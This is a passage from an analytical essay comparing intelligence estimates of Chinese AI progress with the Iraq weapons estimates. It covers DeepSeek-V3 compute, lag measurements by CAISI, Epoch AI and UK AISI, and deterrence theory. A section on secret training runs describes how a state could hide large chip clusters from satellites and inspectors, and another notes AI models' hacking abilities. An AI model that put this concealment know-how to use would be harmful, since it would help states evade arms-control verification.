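A second method estimates compute from the model's size and training data instead of the chips. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, a design called mixture-of-experts. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is also Epoch AI's figure. The two methods agree if utilisation was about 33 per cent, an ordinary value for a large training run.

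*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) calculates 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP using its own formulas. The formulas predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, ten per cent fewer than DeepSeek reported.

The agreement is good evidence, but not proof, that DeepSeek told the truth. Both checks start from the company's own description of the model and its training. Anyone can download V3 and count its parameters, but outsiders cannot verify the number of training tokens or chip-hours. A company could understate its chip-hours, but it would also have to understate the tokens or claim implausibly high utilisation. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people doubted DeepSeek's training figures.

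The most famous number in the report is a cost of $5.576 million. DeepSeek calculated it by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour for 2.664 million chip-hours of main training, 119,000 of teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 of final adjustments. The figure therefore covers one successful run and leaves out earlier experiments, failed attempts, salaries, data and the price of buying the chips. It is useful for comparing V3 with another model on the same basis, but it is a poor measure of how much DeepSeek had spent to get that far, and it puts no upper limit on how many chips the company had.

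### The reaction in January 2025

In January 2025, DeepSeek followed V3 with R1, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. The Korea Times describes R1 as upending global stock markets. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the fall in share prices briefly took hundreds of billions of dollars off the value of large US technology companies.

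R1's performance was new, but V3's chip count, hours and cost had been public for about a month. Investors who were surprised that a Chinese laboratory could train a strong model so cheaply either had not read the V3 report or could not interpret its figures, so the problem was not a gap in collection. Some specialists could interpret them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an analysis of R1's design, training cost and price that the organisation had published by 31 January.

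The market's reaction is evidence about investors, not about what the US intelligence agencies knew, and the agencies may not have been surprised at all. Investors may also have read too much into R1. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that nobody actually used it for economically valuable work. Any conclusion that chips no longer mattered also contradicted DeepSeek's own chief executive, whom *Rethinking LLM Advancement* quotes as saying that the company's problem had never been money, but the bans on shipping advanced chips.

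### How much capability the compute buys

Even an exact figure for training compute isn't enough to predict how good the resulting model will be, because that also depends on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. Estimates of the yearly improvement in algorithmic efficiency range from about three-fold to well over ten-fold.

Suppose a foreign laboratory had the 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train V3 and got no more chips for two years. If efficiency grew three-fold a year, by the end it could train a model that would have taken 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. If efficiency grew ten-fold a year, the figure would be 3.3 × 10²⁶. An analyst who knew the laboratory's compute exactly would still be unsure of this figure by a factor of 11. If the analyst knew only the chip-hours, and utilisation could be anywhere from 20 to 50 per cent, the factor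 would be about 28.

Epoch AI's table allows a rough check on the rate. It lists GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, used less than a sixth of that and scored at least as well on Epoch's capability index. This implies that the compute needed for a given level of capability fell about three-fold a year, or faster if V3 was the better model.

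Other pairs of models give very different answers. The table lists Grok 4, from the US company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 5.8 × 10²⁴. Kimi came out about six months later and apparently used about 1/86 as much compute, yet the two scores are less than a point apart. Efficiency across the industry cannot have grown that fast. Epoch AI marks the Grok figure as speculative, xAI may have used its chips less efficiently, and Moonshot may have learned from other companies' models. Whatever the causes, an analyst who ranked the two laboratories by compute would have badly misjudged how their models compare.

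V3 shows how much training compute depends on a model's design. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* compares it with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which was released five months earlier and performed about as well or worse. Llama took 30.84 million hours on better chips, 11 times as many as V3. Even a ten-fold yearly gain in efficiency would explain only a factor of about 2.6 over five months, so most of the difference must have come from choices the two companies made. For example, V3 used only a small part of its parameters at a time, whereas Llama used all of them. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* concludes that V3 follows the known relationships between a model's size, data and compute. Someone who understood the design could have predicted the low number of hours from published formulas.

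### How far behind the Chinese models are

Because the inputs leave so much uncertainty, most recent assessments measure the models directly. They usually express the result as a lag, the number of months since the best US model was only as good as the Chinese one is now.

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, lag behind the best models of any kind. Many of the strongest open models are Chinese, so they are a reasonable but imperfect stand-in for China. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The average lag was four months, or six when the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the older model's. In an earlier study, which ran from January 2023 to October 2025, the average was three months.

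The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, found a larger gap for a single Chinese model. CAISI (2026) gave DeepSeek V4 Pro nine tests in cybersecurity, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It weighted the fields equally and combined the results using a method from school examinations that estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together. V4 Pro scored level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

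DeepSeek's own results had put V4 Pro level with US models that were only two months old. The difference came largely from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did about as well as the best US model in mathematics, scoring 96 or 97 per cent, but it scored 44 per cent against 78 on PortBench, a private test in which a model has to rewrite programs in another language. Developers can tune a model to a public test, or accidentally include its questions in the training data, but neither is possible with questions they have never seen. CAISI had also chosen its tests before it saw the results.

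In July CAISI tested a newer Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated it level with a US model six months older overall, and with one four months older in cybersecurity. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported a similar result for cybersecurity, based on 70 short tasks and several simulated networks that the model had to attack step by step. GLM-5.2 trailed by four months on the short tasks and by just under seven on the networks, which the institute considers weaker evidence because there are fewer of them. Through most of 2025 the institute had measured gaps of six to ten months.

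| Tester and date | What it tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models, general ability | 4 months (6 on a stricter test) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | About 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
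| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cybersecurity | 6 to 7 months |

Z.ai's own figures for GLM-5.3 looked much better than the result in the last row. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company reported that GLM-5.3 beat two leading US models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on a test of finding known security flaws. The two results are compatible, since one comes from a single public test and the other from a combined index. But this is the second case, after V4 Pro, in which an outside tester put a Chinese model further behind than its developer's figures suggested.

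Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows how much a model's ranking depends on which abilities are tested. In July 2026 it ranked third in the world on a general index by the company Artificial Analysis, according to the Korea Times. That same month the two government institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which found it far behind the leading US models at hacking. In a simulated attack of 32 steps, K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best US models averaged between 28 and 29. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, K3 never gained full control, while the best US models did so 20 times on average. By September K3 had fallen to ninth on the general index because other companies had released better models.

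Bloomberg Intelligence sees a smaller gap. It put the gap at 3 per cent in October 2026, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*. The 3 per cent figure comes from LiveBench, a set of tests on which DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. This percentage does not convert into months. When all the leading models score well on a test, the best one has little room to score higher than the rest, as V4 Pro's mathematics results show.

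Assessments of the trend also differ. CAISI's May report showed the United States pulling away, but The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* points out that the gap on Artificial Analysis' index had stayed fairly constant. It adds that CAISI, as a government body, probably has a political agenda. That is a fair reason for caution, although CAISI's July result for cybersecurity matches the British one. In late November 2026 Tom's Hardware reported a forecast that the lag might grow to nine months, because the United States had tightened its rules on renting chips and American companies had made distillation harder.

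Tests can understate or overstate the gap. *How far behind are open models?* compares public tests with private ones and finds that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It also warns that testing Chinese models through outside hosting companies may mean testing a degraded version, which would make the gap look too large. CAISI avoided this problem with GLM-5.2 by downloading the model and running it on servers it controlled.

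On this evidence, the best Chinese models that outsiders could test in 2026 were probably four to eight months behind the best American ones, and further behind on unfamiliar problems than on public tests. That is a much narrower range than anyone could get by counting chips.

### What the tests miss

Testers can measure only the models they can use. Epoch AI notes that leading US companies do not always release their most capable models, for safety, business or competitive reasons, so the true American lead may be larger than Epoch AI's figures show. A Chinese laboratory could also hold back a model, which would make the true lead smaller. The published measurements cannot show which effect is greater.

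Developers also control how thoroughly outsiders can test the models they release. The two institutes could run only some of their tests before Moonshot published Kimi K3's parameters, because of the way the company was hosting the model. They had to estimate its overall hacking ability from one set of 41 tasks. Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, foreign testers would lose their most reliable evidence, and analysts would have to go back to relying on evidence from chips, power lines and secret sources.

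Distillation makes even a good test score harder to interpret, because the score doesn't show how the developer achieved it. A laboratory that copied part of its model's ability from an American model might not be able to make the next advance alone. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the weak hacking results of Moonshot's K3.

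A model's lag in months is also a poor guide to whether it is good enough for a particular use. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind in cybersecurity, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for roughly $1,000 each. Someone planning such an attack would not need the best model. How much a government can do with a model depends partly on how many copies it can run at once, so the number of chips still matters to the estimate.

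No test of a model shows what its developer or its government intends to do with it. Breakout estimates have the same limit. They estimate how soon Iran could have enough uranium for a bomb if it chose to make one, but analysts need other kinds of intelligence to judge whether it will.

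## Whether the gaps are wider for AI than for weapons

Weak science and technology intelligence could matter more for AI than for weapons because the gaps in collection, expertise and judgment may be wider, making the agencies more likely to be wrong, or because each mistake may do more harm. The agencies might understand a rival's AI better than they understood Iraq's weapons and still suffer more from a single mistake. But the total harm depends partly on how often they are wrong, so the first question is how wide the gaps are.

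Four premises support the view that the gaps are wider:

1. A foreign AI programme gives fewer reliable outward signs of its capability than a weapons programme does.
2. The people who understand AI work mostly in private companies, and the government has fewer of them than it had nuclear experts.
3. AI changes faster than the agencies can write and review an estimate.
4. AI has no agreed threshold comparable to a nuclear test, so analysts cannot say what they are looking for.

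Several writers on AI and deterrence have made parts of this argument, but the comparison with the commission's weapons cases is an inference throughout. The comparison also depends on the weapon, because the premises mostly contrast AI with nuclear weapons, which require large plants and unusual materials. Biological weapons require neither, so AI may differ much less from them.

### Fewer outward signs

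In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described a form of deterrence that they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States would keep one another from seizing dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. This requires each state to know how far the others have got. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that states often will not know. Computing power, chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but progress also depends on algorithms, model design and learning more from the same data.

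The article describes two hypothetical mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud service. Or they might miss a powerful new model design altogether. Actual models trained with very different amounts of compute have scored about the same on tests, which supports the general point.

However, analysts don't need to infer a model's ability from chips if they can use the model. When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, CAISI tested it and found that it was the most capable Chinese model at the time but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, which a count of chips could not have shown. Before 2003, American analysts could not test an Iraqi weapons plant this way, and the agencies argued for more than a year about samples of aluminum tubes.

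The Chinese government also encourages companies to publish. In a joint report with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) notes that China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". State investment funds and state-owned shareholders help the leading developers bear heavy losses while selling at low prices. This policy of winning users abroad gives foreign testers a steady supply of models.

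The policy could change, though. The committees report that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Carlos Perez of the security company TrustedSec says in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* (2026) that China already runs models that are not publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than public comparisons suggest. He gives no example, and his claim is hard to check because outsiders would have no access to such models.

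The evidence that developers hold back their best systems is stronger for American developers. In the spring of 2026, the developer of the American model Mythos Preview considered it too dangerous for general release. A Chinese analyst who tested only the American models on sale at the time would have underestimated what American companies could do, especially in hacking. But that analyst could have read about Mythos Preview, because its existence was public. A laboratory working for a government might not announce such a model.

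The first premise is therefore wrong as a general statement, because outsiders can learn more about a released AI model than they could about almost any foreign weapon. But the premise may well be right about the models that matter most to an intelligence agency, which are the ones outsiders can't use.

### Where the experts work

AI Snake Oil's *AGI is not a milestone* estimates that there are hundreds of thousands of AI technologists, and notes that they work in the private sector rather than in government laboratories. By contrast, the American and Soviet governments kept their bomb scientists isolated, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The US government therefore had its own nuclear experts, and during the dispute over the aluminium tubes WINPAC could ask Oak Ridge to run tests.

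According to a study of the Iraq failure published by the CIA, policymakers deferred to the intelligence agencies on Iraq's weapons because secret information and technical analysis seemed to give the agencies unique expertise. The same policymakers apparently paid little attention to the agencies' analysis of Iraqi politics and culture after Saddam, which turned out to be right. On AI, company researchers have at least as good a claim to expertise as government analysts, so policymakers have less reason to defer to the agencies. That could protect policymakers from another confident mistake or lead them to ignore a correct warning.

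It is harder to show that the government is short of AI experts, because a profession whose members mostly work in companies can still supply the few hundred people an agency needs. In 2005 the commissioners described obstacles that could apply to AI. They wrote in *Analysis* that top outside experts were unwilling to work for what the agencies usually paid. They also wrote that the security clearance process often made it hard to recruit people with the most experience living and working among the groups the agencies were interested in. If the clearance process still does this, it could exclude some of the people who know Chinese AI best, such as researchers who have worked in Chinese laboratories.

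But the commissioners were writing about analysts in general, two decades ago, so their remarks cannot show how many AI specialists the agencies employ now, or whether they are scarcer than nuclear specialists were. CAISI's tests are evidence against a shortage, since they show that at least one part of the government can find people able to examine a leading model. The second premise is plausible, but the evidence for the number of experts is much weaker than the evidence for where most of them work.

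The concentration of experts in companies makes them harder for the agencies to hire, but it may also make information easier to collect. *AGI is not a milestone* argues that so many people cannot keep secrets, and that knowledge of how to build models therefore spreads quickly between countries.

Moreover, the leading AI companies are American, so officials can consult the people who build the most capable systems. The agencies had nobody comparable to ask about biological weapons. In 2026 the two House committees consulted AI developers and cybersecurity executives, and obtained documents and briefings from three companies that use or build on AI models: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor.

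Companies have a commercial interest in the answer, however. The committees found that Chinese models were spreading through the American economy because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best. An American developer that describes them as dangerous, or as copies of its own work, could benefit if the government restricts them. It might also want to tell investors that its Chinese rivals are far behind. Because companies could gain from either exaggerating the threat or playing it down, officials cannot correct for this interest just by discounting every warning.

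One of the committees' main claims shows the difficulty. In September 2026 an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber attacks on its own about as well as Mythos Preview. The House Homeland Security Committee and its partner concluded that nobody could still assume Chinese models were safely six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. But by their own account, Mythos Preview had been judged too dangerous to release only five months earlier. The developer's claim therefore implies a lag of roughly five months, within the four to seven months that independent testers have measured for hacking.

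So the developer's claim is believable, but it does not show that the American lead has suddenly collapsed. More worryingly, it implies that a model five months behind can still be dangerous. The committees also cite the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which includes CAISI, as calling Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. This claim is weaker than the developer's, but it comes from a body that doesn't sell a competing product. Where the government can run its own tests, it depends less on what companies tell it.

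### Whether estimates go out of date

National Intelligence Estimates vary in how long they take, and the hurried 2002 estimate on Iraq shows that the agencies can work quickly under pressure. Other official work gives a rough idea of the usual pace. The Intelligence Science Board's 2006 review took about five months, and the two House committees took seven, from April to November 2026. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes its threat assessment once a year. The 18 March 2026 edition called China the most capable competitor in AI, according to The Cipher Brief.

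Chinese companies kept releasing new models while the House committees were working. The Korea Times lists a preview of DeepSeek's V4 in April, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in June, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and a preview of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max in July, and GLM-5.3 in August. A five-month study that started in July and took Kimi K3's third place in the world as its baseline would have been out of date by September, because newer models had overtaken Kimi K3 by then. The annual threat assessment has a similar problem. The best Chinese models are less than a year behind the American ones, so by the time one edition comes out, they can have reached the level American models were at when the previous edition was published.

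Time mattered less for the aluminium tubes. The agencies had more than a year and a half to study them before the estimate, and the tubes stayed the same size throughout. This contrast is an inference, and it does not extend to every weapons programme. A country that already has highly enriched uranium may be able to produce enough for a bomb in weeks.

Analysts deal with this in the nuclear case by keeping a calculation ready and updating its numbers as new information arrives. They could do the same with AI, and governments have shown that they can test a model quickly. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its parameters by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI produced a preliminary assessment of its hacking ability between those dates. The assessment covered only one kind of ability, and the institutes did not have to reconcile it with secret reports or the dissents of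 a dozen agencies. But it does show that steps other than testing take up most of the time.

An assessment is harder to update when the formula is uncertain as well as the inputs. A centrifuge's output changes little from year to year, but estimates of the yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency differ widely. An analyst who enters a new chip count every month still has to choose one of those estimates.

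The amount of reading also limits analysts. The commissioners cited a 1994 study in *Analysis* that found analysts scanning 200 to 300 documents in two hours each day just to find reports worth writing about. They calculated that if the volume had doubled since, and analysts also had to connect names and events across documents, keeping up would take a whole working day. AI adds a large technical literature to that reading. Software can now do much more of the sorting than it could in 2005, so the estimate illustrates the problem better than it measures today's workload.

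The answers to some important questions about AI change more slowly than the models do. The Cipher Brief points out that armed forces take years to absorb AI, and calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless for military purposes. *AGI is not a milestone* makes the same argument about the economy, where electricity and computing took decades to spread. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes Chinese goals that run to 2030, including an AI industry worth $100 billion and more than $1 trillion of added value in other industries. An estimate of how well China's army or factories were using AI could remain useful for a year or more.

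Hacking is an exception, because an attacker can put a model to use without reorganising an army. The House committees describe breaches at large South Korean banks and other financial institutions over a few days in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool that tests networks for weaknesses, running on a DeepSeek model. An annual estimate of foreign hacking ability would be a poor guide to a threat like this.

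AI Frontiers goes further and considers a "fast takeoff", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advance to superintelligence within minutes, hours or days. No written estimate could keep up with that, but it remains a hypothesis, and the Chinese advances of 2026 took weeks or months. The third premise is correct for model rankings and for what hackers can do with the models, but much less convincing for military power as a whole.

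### What analysts would be looking for

American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet Union's secret first atomic test in 1949. The Modern War Institute notes that some senior American officials still did not want to believe that their monopoly was over, and accepted it only after seeing more evidence. The institute doubts that the first superintelligent AI will leave comparable evidence, and expects people to recognize such a system gradually and to argue about whether it has arrived.

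According to *AGI is not a milestone*, the more than 20 definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI) fall into three groups. Some refer to effects on the world, such as doing most paid work better than people. These depend on how widely businesses adopt AI, so nobody can apply them to a system in a laboratory. Others refer to what happens inside the system, such as whether it truly understands, which is very difficult to observe. The rest refer to test scores, which developers can raise without making a system more useful.

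Tests also become less informative as AI systems approach the ability of human experts. Manheim points out in *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability* that testers judge a medical AI against cases that human experts have already assessed. This method works while the experts are better than the AI, but it cannot show how far an AI has surpassed them.

Proposed AI treaties disagree widely on how much training compute to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the limits in four proposals. The strictest would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the two most permissive would ban them above 10²⁷, a thousand times as much. DeepSeek-V3 would be illegal under the strictest proposal but far below the limit in the two most permissive. Nuclear specialists, by contrast, usually assume the same amount of uranium for one bomb. MIRI, a research institute that works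 on the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *Refining MAIM* that plans for deterrence have the same weakness, because their red lines are unclear and nobody can monitor them.

A rival may not be aiming for the threshold that American analysts have in mind. RAND reports that people in Washington sometimes describe a race to AGI, whereas discussion in Beijing is less abstract and focuses on industrial uses. An analyst looking for signs that China is racing to AGI could misread or ignore an investment in factory robots.

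The comparison with a nuclear test is not entirely fair, though, because a test comes at the end of a programme, and the commission's hardest cases were about countries that had never conducted one. Analysts had to use earlier markers, such as the purchase of centrifuge parts, and they argued about what those markers meant. AI analysts can choose markers too. Toner (2026), in *The term AGI is almost useless*, recommends replacing "AGI" with specific milestones, such as AI that fully automates AI research or that is as adaptable as a person. Testers already use narrower milestones, such as whether a model can complete every step of a simulated attack on a network.

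*AGI is not a milestone* raises a more radical objection. If AI has no sudden turning point, analysts who fail to identify one have missed nothing, and they should track many abilities and how people use them. This is only partly reassuring, because the article also allows that AI might improve itself without limit, and it supports early warning of that. The fourth premise therefore has to be narrower. Analysts can say what they are looking for, but they disagree about which marker matters most. How much that disagreement harms their assessments depends on the case.

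### A secret training run

A state might train a powerful model in an undisclosed data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find such a site if it has the computing power of about 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which draws about 10 megawatts of electricity. Sites of this size have large water-cooled chillers that look out of place beside a fairly small building. A site equivalent to 1,000 chips has cooling equipment that looks like a hotel's or a supermarket's, and a site equivalent to 100 fits into a 12-metre container.

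Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 10,000 rests on a single study by Joshua Clymer, whose software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the ones below. They add that an intelligence agency might do better than public research, but that detection would be harder if a state deliberately hid its chips. In that case, they could not rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents.

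Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's roughly 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners. It had located the buildings that house only 15 per cent, because it was looking only for large sites. Much of the rest is probably traceable, which leaves perhaps a million chips unaccounted for. That is a rough limit on the largest cluster anyone could be hiding.

The 2,048 chips that DeepSeek reported using for V3 would draw roughly two megawatts, too little for satellites to reliably find a secret run of that size. At a third of their top speed, 10,000 hidden H100s could match Epoch AI's estimate of the compute used for Kimi K2.5 in about three weeks, but they would need nearly five years to match its estimate for xAI's Grok 4. With 100,000 chips, matching the Grok 4 estimate would take about six months. Runs that use as much compute as Grok 4 are therefore hard to hide, but an efficient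 developer may not need that much.

A state could in principle hide 100,000 chips. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) concludes that a state could train a model on that many chips under the sea, but that the constant hands-on maintenance would be extremely difficult. Maintenance would be much easier in mines or excavated caverns, though the digging would be harder to conceal. According to Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, and the reactors on some aircraft carriers can produce that much. A state might therefore be able to power such a site without the public grid.

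A state could also divide the work among many small sites, which Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, regard as a growing challenge for inspectors. Or it could put the chips in concealed rooms at a declared data centre, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) discusses. Spies and informers are among the best ways to detect all of these methods. Scher and Thiergart rate human sources as highly feasible, and Baker and colleagues suggest checking the records of companies that supply data centres. Nobody knows how likely a secret project is, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists the size of the risk as an open research question.

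None of this is clearly worse than the nuclear case, where Iraq also hid its enrichment work before 1991. But a hidden data centre is harder to assess once it is found. Inspectors at a hidden enrichment plant can measure its uranium and calculate how close it is to a bomb, while analysts who find a data centre still don't know how good the model is. Without an agreed threshold, they also can't say how good it would have to be to cause alarm.

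### A stolen model

A state that copies the parameters of a finished AI model can use it at once if it has enough chips to run it, whereas a state that steals a bomb design still has to obtain uranium or plutonium and build the bomb. Satellites would have no training run to detect. AI Frontiers described security at Western laboratories in August 2025 as shockingly lax, even at the largest companies, so model theft was a realistic concern.

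The lack of a threshold would matter least if a model were stolen. The American developer would already have tested it, so analysts would know what the thief could do with it. They would need to establish whether the theft had happened, and the earliest evidence would probably be in the company's computer records. A shortage of AI experts in government would matter less than the company's willingness to report what it found.

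Distillation is a milder and better documented form of copying. The House committees write that federal investigations found major Chinese developers using proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers. Again, the American companies hold much of the evidence. The committees call the collected answers stolen intelligence, while several Chinese companies deny relying on them. An outside tester cannot settle the dispute by scoring the Chinese models.

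### A lead in automated research

A laboratory might use AI to do its AI research and so improve faster than its rivals. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* calls this "intelligence recursion" and considers it the most plausible path to dominance through AI. Such a lead could exist for some time without a new product or building, or a larger order for chips. The laboratory could move some of its chips from serving customers to running experiments, and satellites would not show the change.

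Toner is right that full automation of AI research is a clearer milestone than AGI, but this does not help outsiders much, because almost all the evidence would be inside the rival's laboratory: which tasks the systems complete, how often people have to step in, and how much faster the work goes. Outsiders would see the results only when a later model turned out to be better than they expected.

AI Snake Oil gives reasons to expect a slower process: AI already does a significant part of AI research, and shortages of computing power and the need to gather real-world data could limit how much more it adds. A gradual increase in AI's contribution would give analysts more time, but they would have no single event to report.

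The four premises are strongest together in this case. The signs are internal, the people who could interpret them mostly work for AI companies, the results may come quickly, and the milestone is invisible from outside. This case also has the least evidence behind it, because no outsider has yet observed such a lead in a rival state.

### Which gap is wider

Applied to the four premises and the three hard cases, the distinction between the gaps gives a mixed answer. Every comparison in this table is an inference:

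| Gap | Foreign AI compared with weapons | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, released models | Narrower | Anyone can test them |
| Collection, secret or internal work | At least as wide | Small sites, stolen copies and automated research leave few traces |
| Expertise | Probably wider inside government | Most specialists work for companies |
| Judgment | Unclear | The same habits could return, but nobody has measured them |

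The expertise gap is the most likely to be wider for AI. Someone in the US government understood the technology behind every disputed piece of Iraqi equipment, but the people who understand the newest AI methods may work for companies with something to sell. The reaction to DeepSeek fits this account. AI Frontiers quotes a Cipher Brief article reporting that senior policymakers under both Biden and Trump said they were surprised by the company's success, which the article took as a sign that the agencies had not warned them. A collection gap probably doesn't explain this, since DeepSeek had already published the basic figures for V3. But policymakers' surprise is weak evidence about analysts, because someone may have written a warning that never reached the policymakers. That would be a failure of judgment rather than expertise.

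The collection gap may be narrower than it was for Iraq, as long as Chinese developers go on publishing models close to their best.

The judgment gap is the hardest to compare. Analysts could come to assume that China is always six months behind, or that a count of chips measures progress, as firmly as they once assumed that Saddam had weapons of mass destruction. Researchers argue about both assumptions in public, so an analyst can find the opposing case more easily than on Iraq, but an official can also more easily find an expert who agrees with him.

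## What a wrong estimate can lead to

Even if the agencies misjudge foreign AI no more often than they misjudged weapons, each mistake could do more harm. Overestimating a rival may lead their government to start a needless war or rush its own AI programme, while underestimating one may leave it unprepared. Iraq is the best-known case of harm from an overestimate, but scholars still disagree about how much the estimates contributed to the invasion.

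### Whether the estimates caused the Iraq war

Paul Pillar, the National Intelligence Officer for the Near East and South Asia from 2000 to 2005, coordinated the agencies' assessments of Iraq. In *Intelligence, Policy, and the War in Iraq* (2006), he argued that the Bush administration decided to invade without relying on those assessments, then publicly used intelligence to justify the decision. Congress, not the administration, had asked for the October 2002 estimate. The Carnegie Endowment's *Pillar of Truth* (2006) highlights his statement that no policymaker in the administration asked him for an assessment of Iraq until a year into the war.

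Pillar also wrote that if the intelligence as a whole had any implication for policy, it was to avoid war, or at least to prepare for a "messy aftermath". Officials following the agencies' advice would presumably have taken that part seriously too.

His argument has two weaknesses. He had a reason to play down the agencies' influence, since he had been responsible for much of their work. Policymakers can also be influenced by assessments they never requested. Bush received the President's Daily Brief every day without asking for it, and the commissioners thought it more misleading than the estimate.

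Historians and political scientists divide along similar lines. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (Stieb, 2023) sorts them into a security school and a hegemony school. The security school, led by the historian Melvyn Leffler, holds that the attacks of September 2001 made officials unwilling to tolerate a hostile state with suspected weapons and links to terrorists. In this view, officials exaggerated the threat but sincerely believed in it. The hegemony school, which includes Pillar, holds that the weapons were a pretext for extending American power, a goal several senior officials had held for years.

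Because scholars have seen only a fraction of the government's documents, much of the dispute is about whom to believe. The security school mostly accepts what officials said about their motives unless clear evidence contradicts it. The hegemony school answers that officials had strong incentives to hide their more ideological motives.

Both schools can accept that the weapons claims made the war easier to justify. Kaufmann, in *The Marketplace That Failed*, blames a failure of public debate over Iraq, in which inflated claims about a nonexistent nuclear programme went largely uncorrected. Congress authorised the use of force within two weeks of receiving the estimate, and Powell presented the claims about mobile laboratories to the United Nations. If the agencies had admitted in the estimate how little they knew, some members of Congress and some allies would probably have been harder to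 persuade. It is impossible to know whether Bush would have invaded anyway. The case that the estimates helped the war happen is therefore stronger than the case that they started it.

### A theory of mistaken wars

In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, political scientists at Yale, think that uncertainty about Iraq's weapons caused the war. They treat it as a preventive war, one meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later rather than to forestall an imminent attack. Their argument starts from the fact that a state has to invest in new weapons well before it can use them. During that delay, its enemy can still attack before it has to face those weapons.

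If an enemy could see every investment a state made in weapons that would shift the balance of power, it could credibly threaten to attack as soon as one began. The state would then have no reason to start, and peace would hold however large the shift would have been. If the state can hide the work, it may hope to finish before anyone notices. Its enemy knows this and may attack without conclusive evidence, sometimes hitting a state that was building nothing. Debs and Monteiro call such wars "mistaken" rather than "accidental", because the attacker intends the war.

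*What Caused the Iraq War?* (2013), an online exchange with a critic, applies the theory to Iraq. After the easy victory of 1991, American leaders expected few losses in another war with Iraq. The attacks of 2001 made them less confident of detecting threats in time and more afraid of what might happen if they missed one, including Iraq passing a nuclear weapon to terrorists. North Korea had an actual nuclear programme, but its conventional forces could do enormous damage to the United States and its allies. The United States also had few options against North Korea even before that country had a bomb, so a North Korean bomb would change less than an Iraqi one.

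A much simplified version of the argument fits in one line. Attack pays only if

*p* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the rival has a dangerous programme, *L* is the loss the programme would bring, and *C* is the cost of war. Dividing by *L* gives the probability above which attack pays, *C*/*L*.

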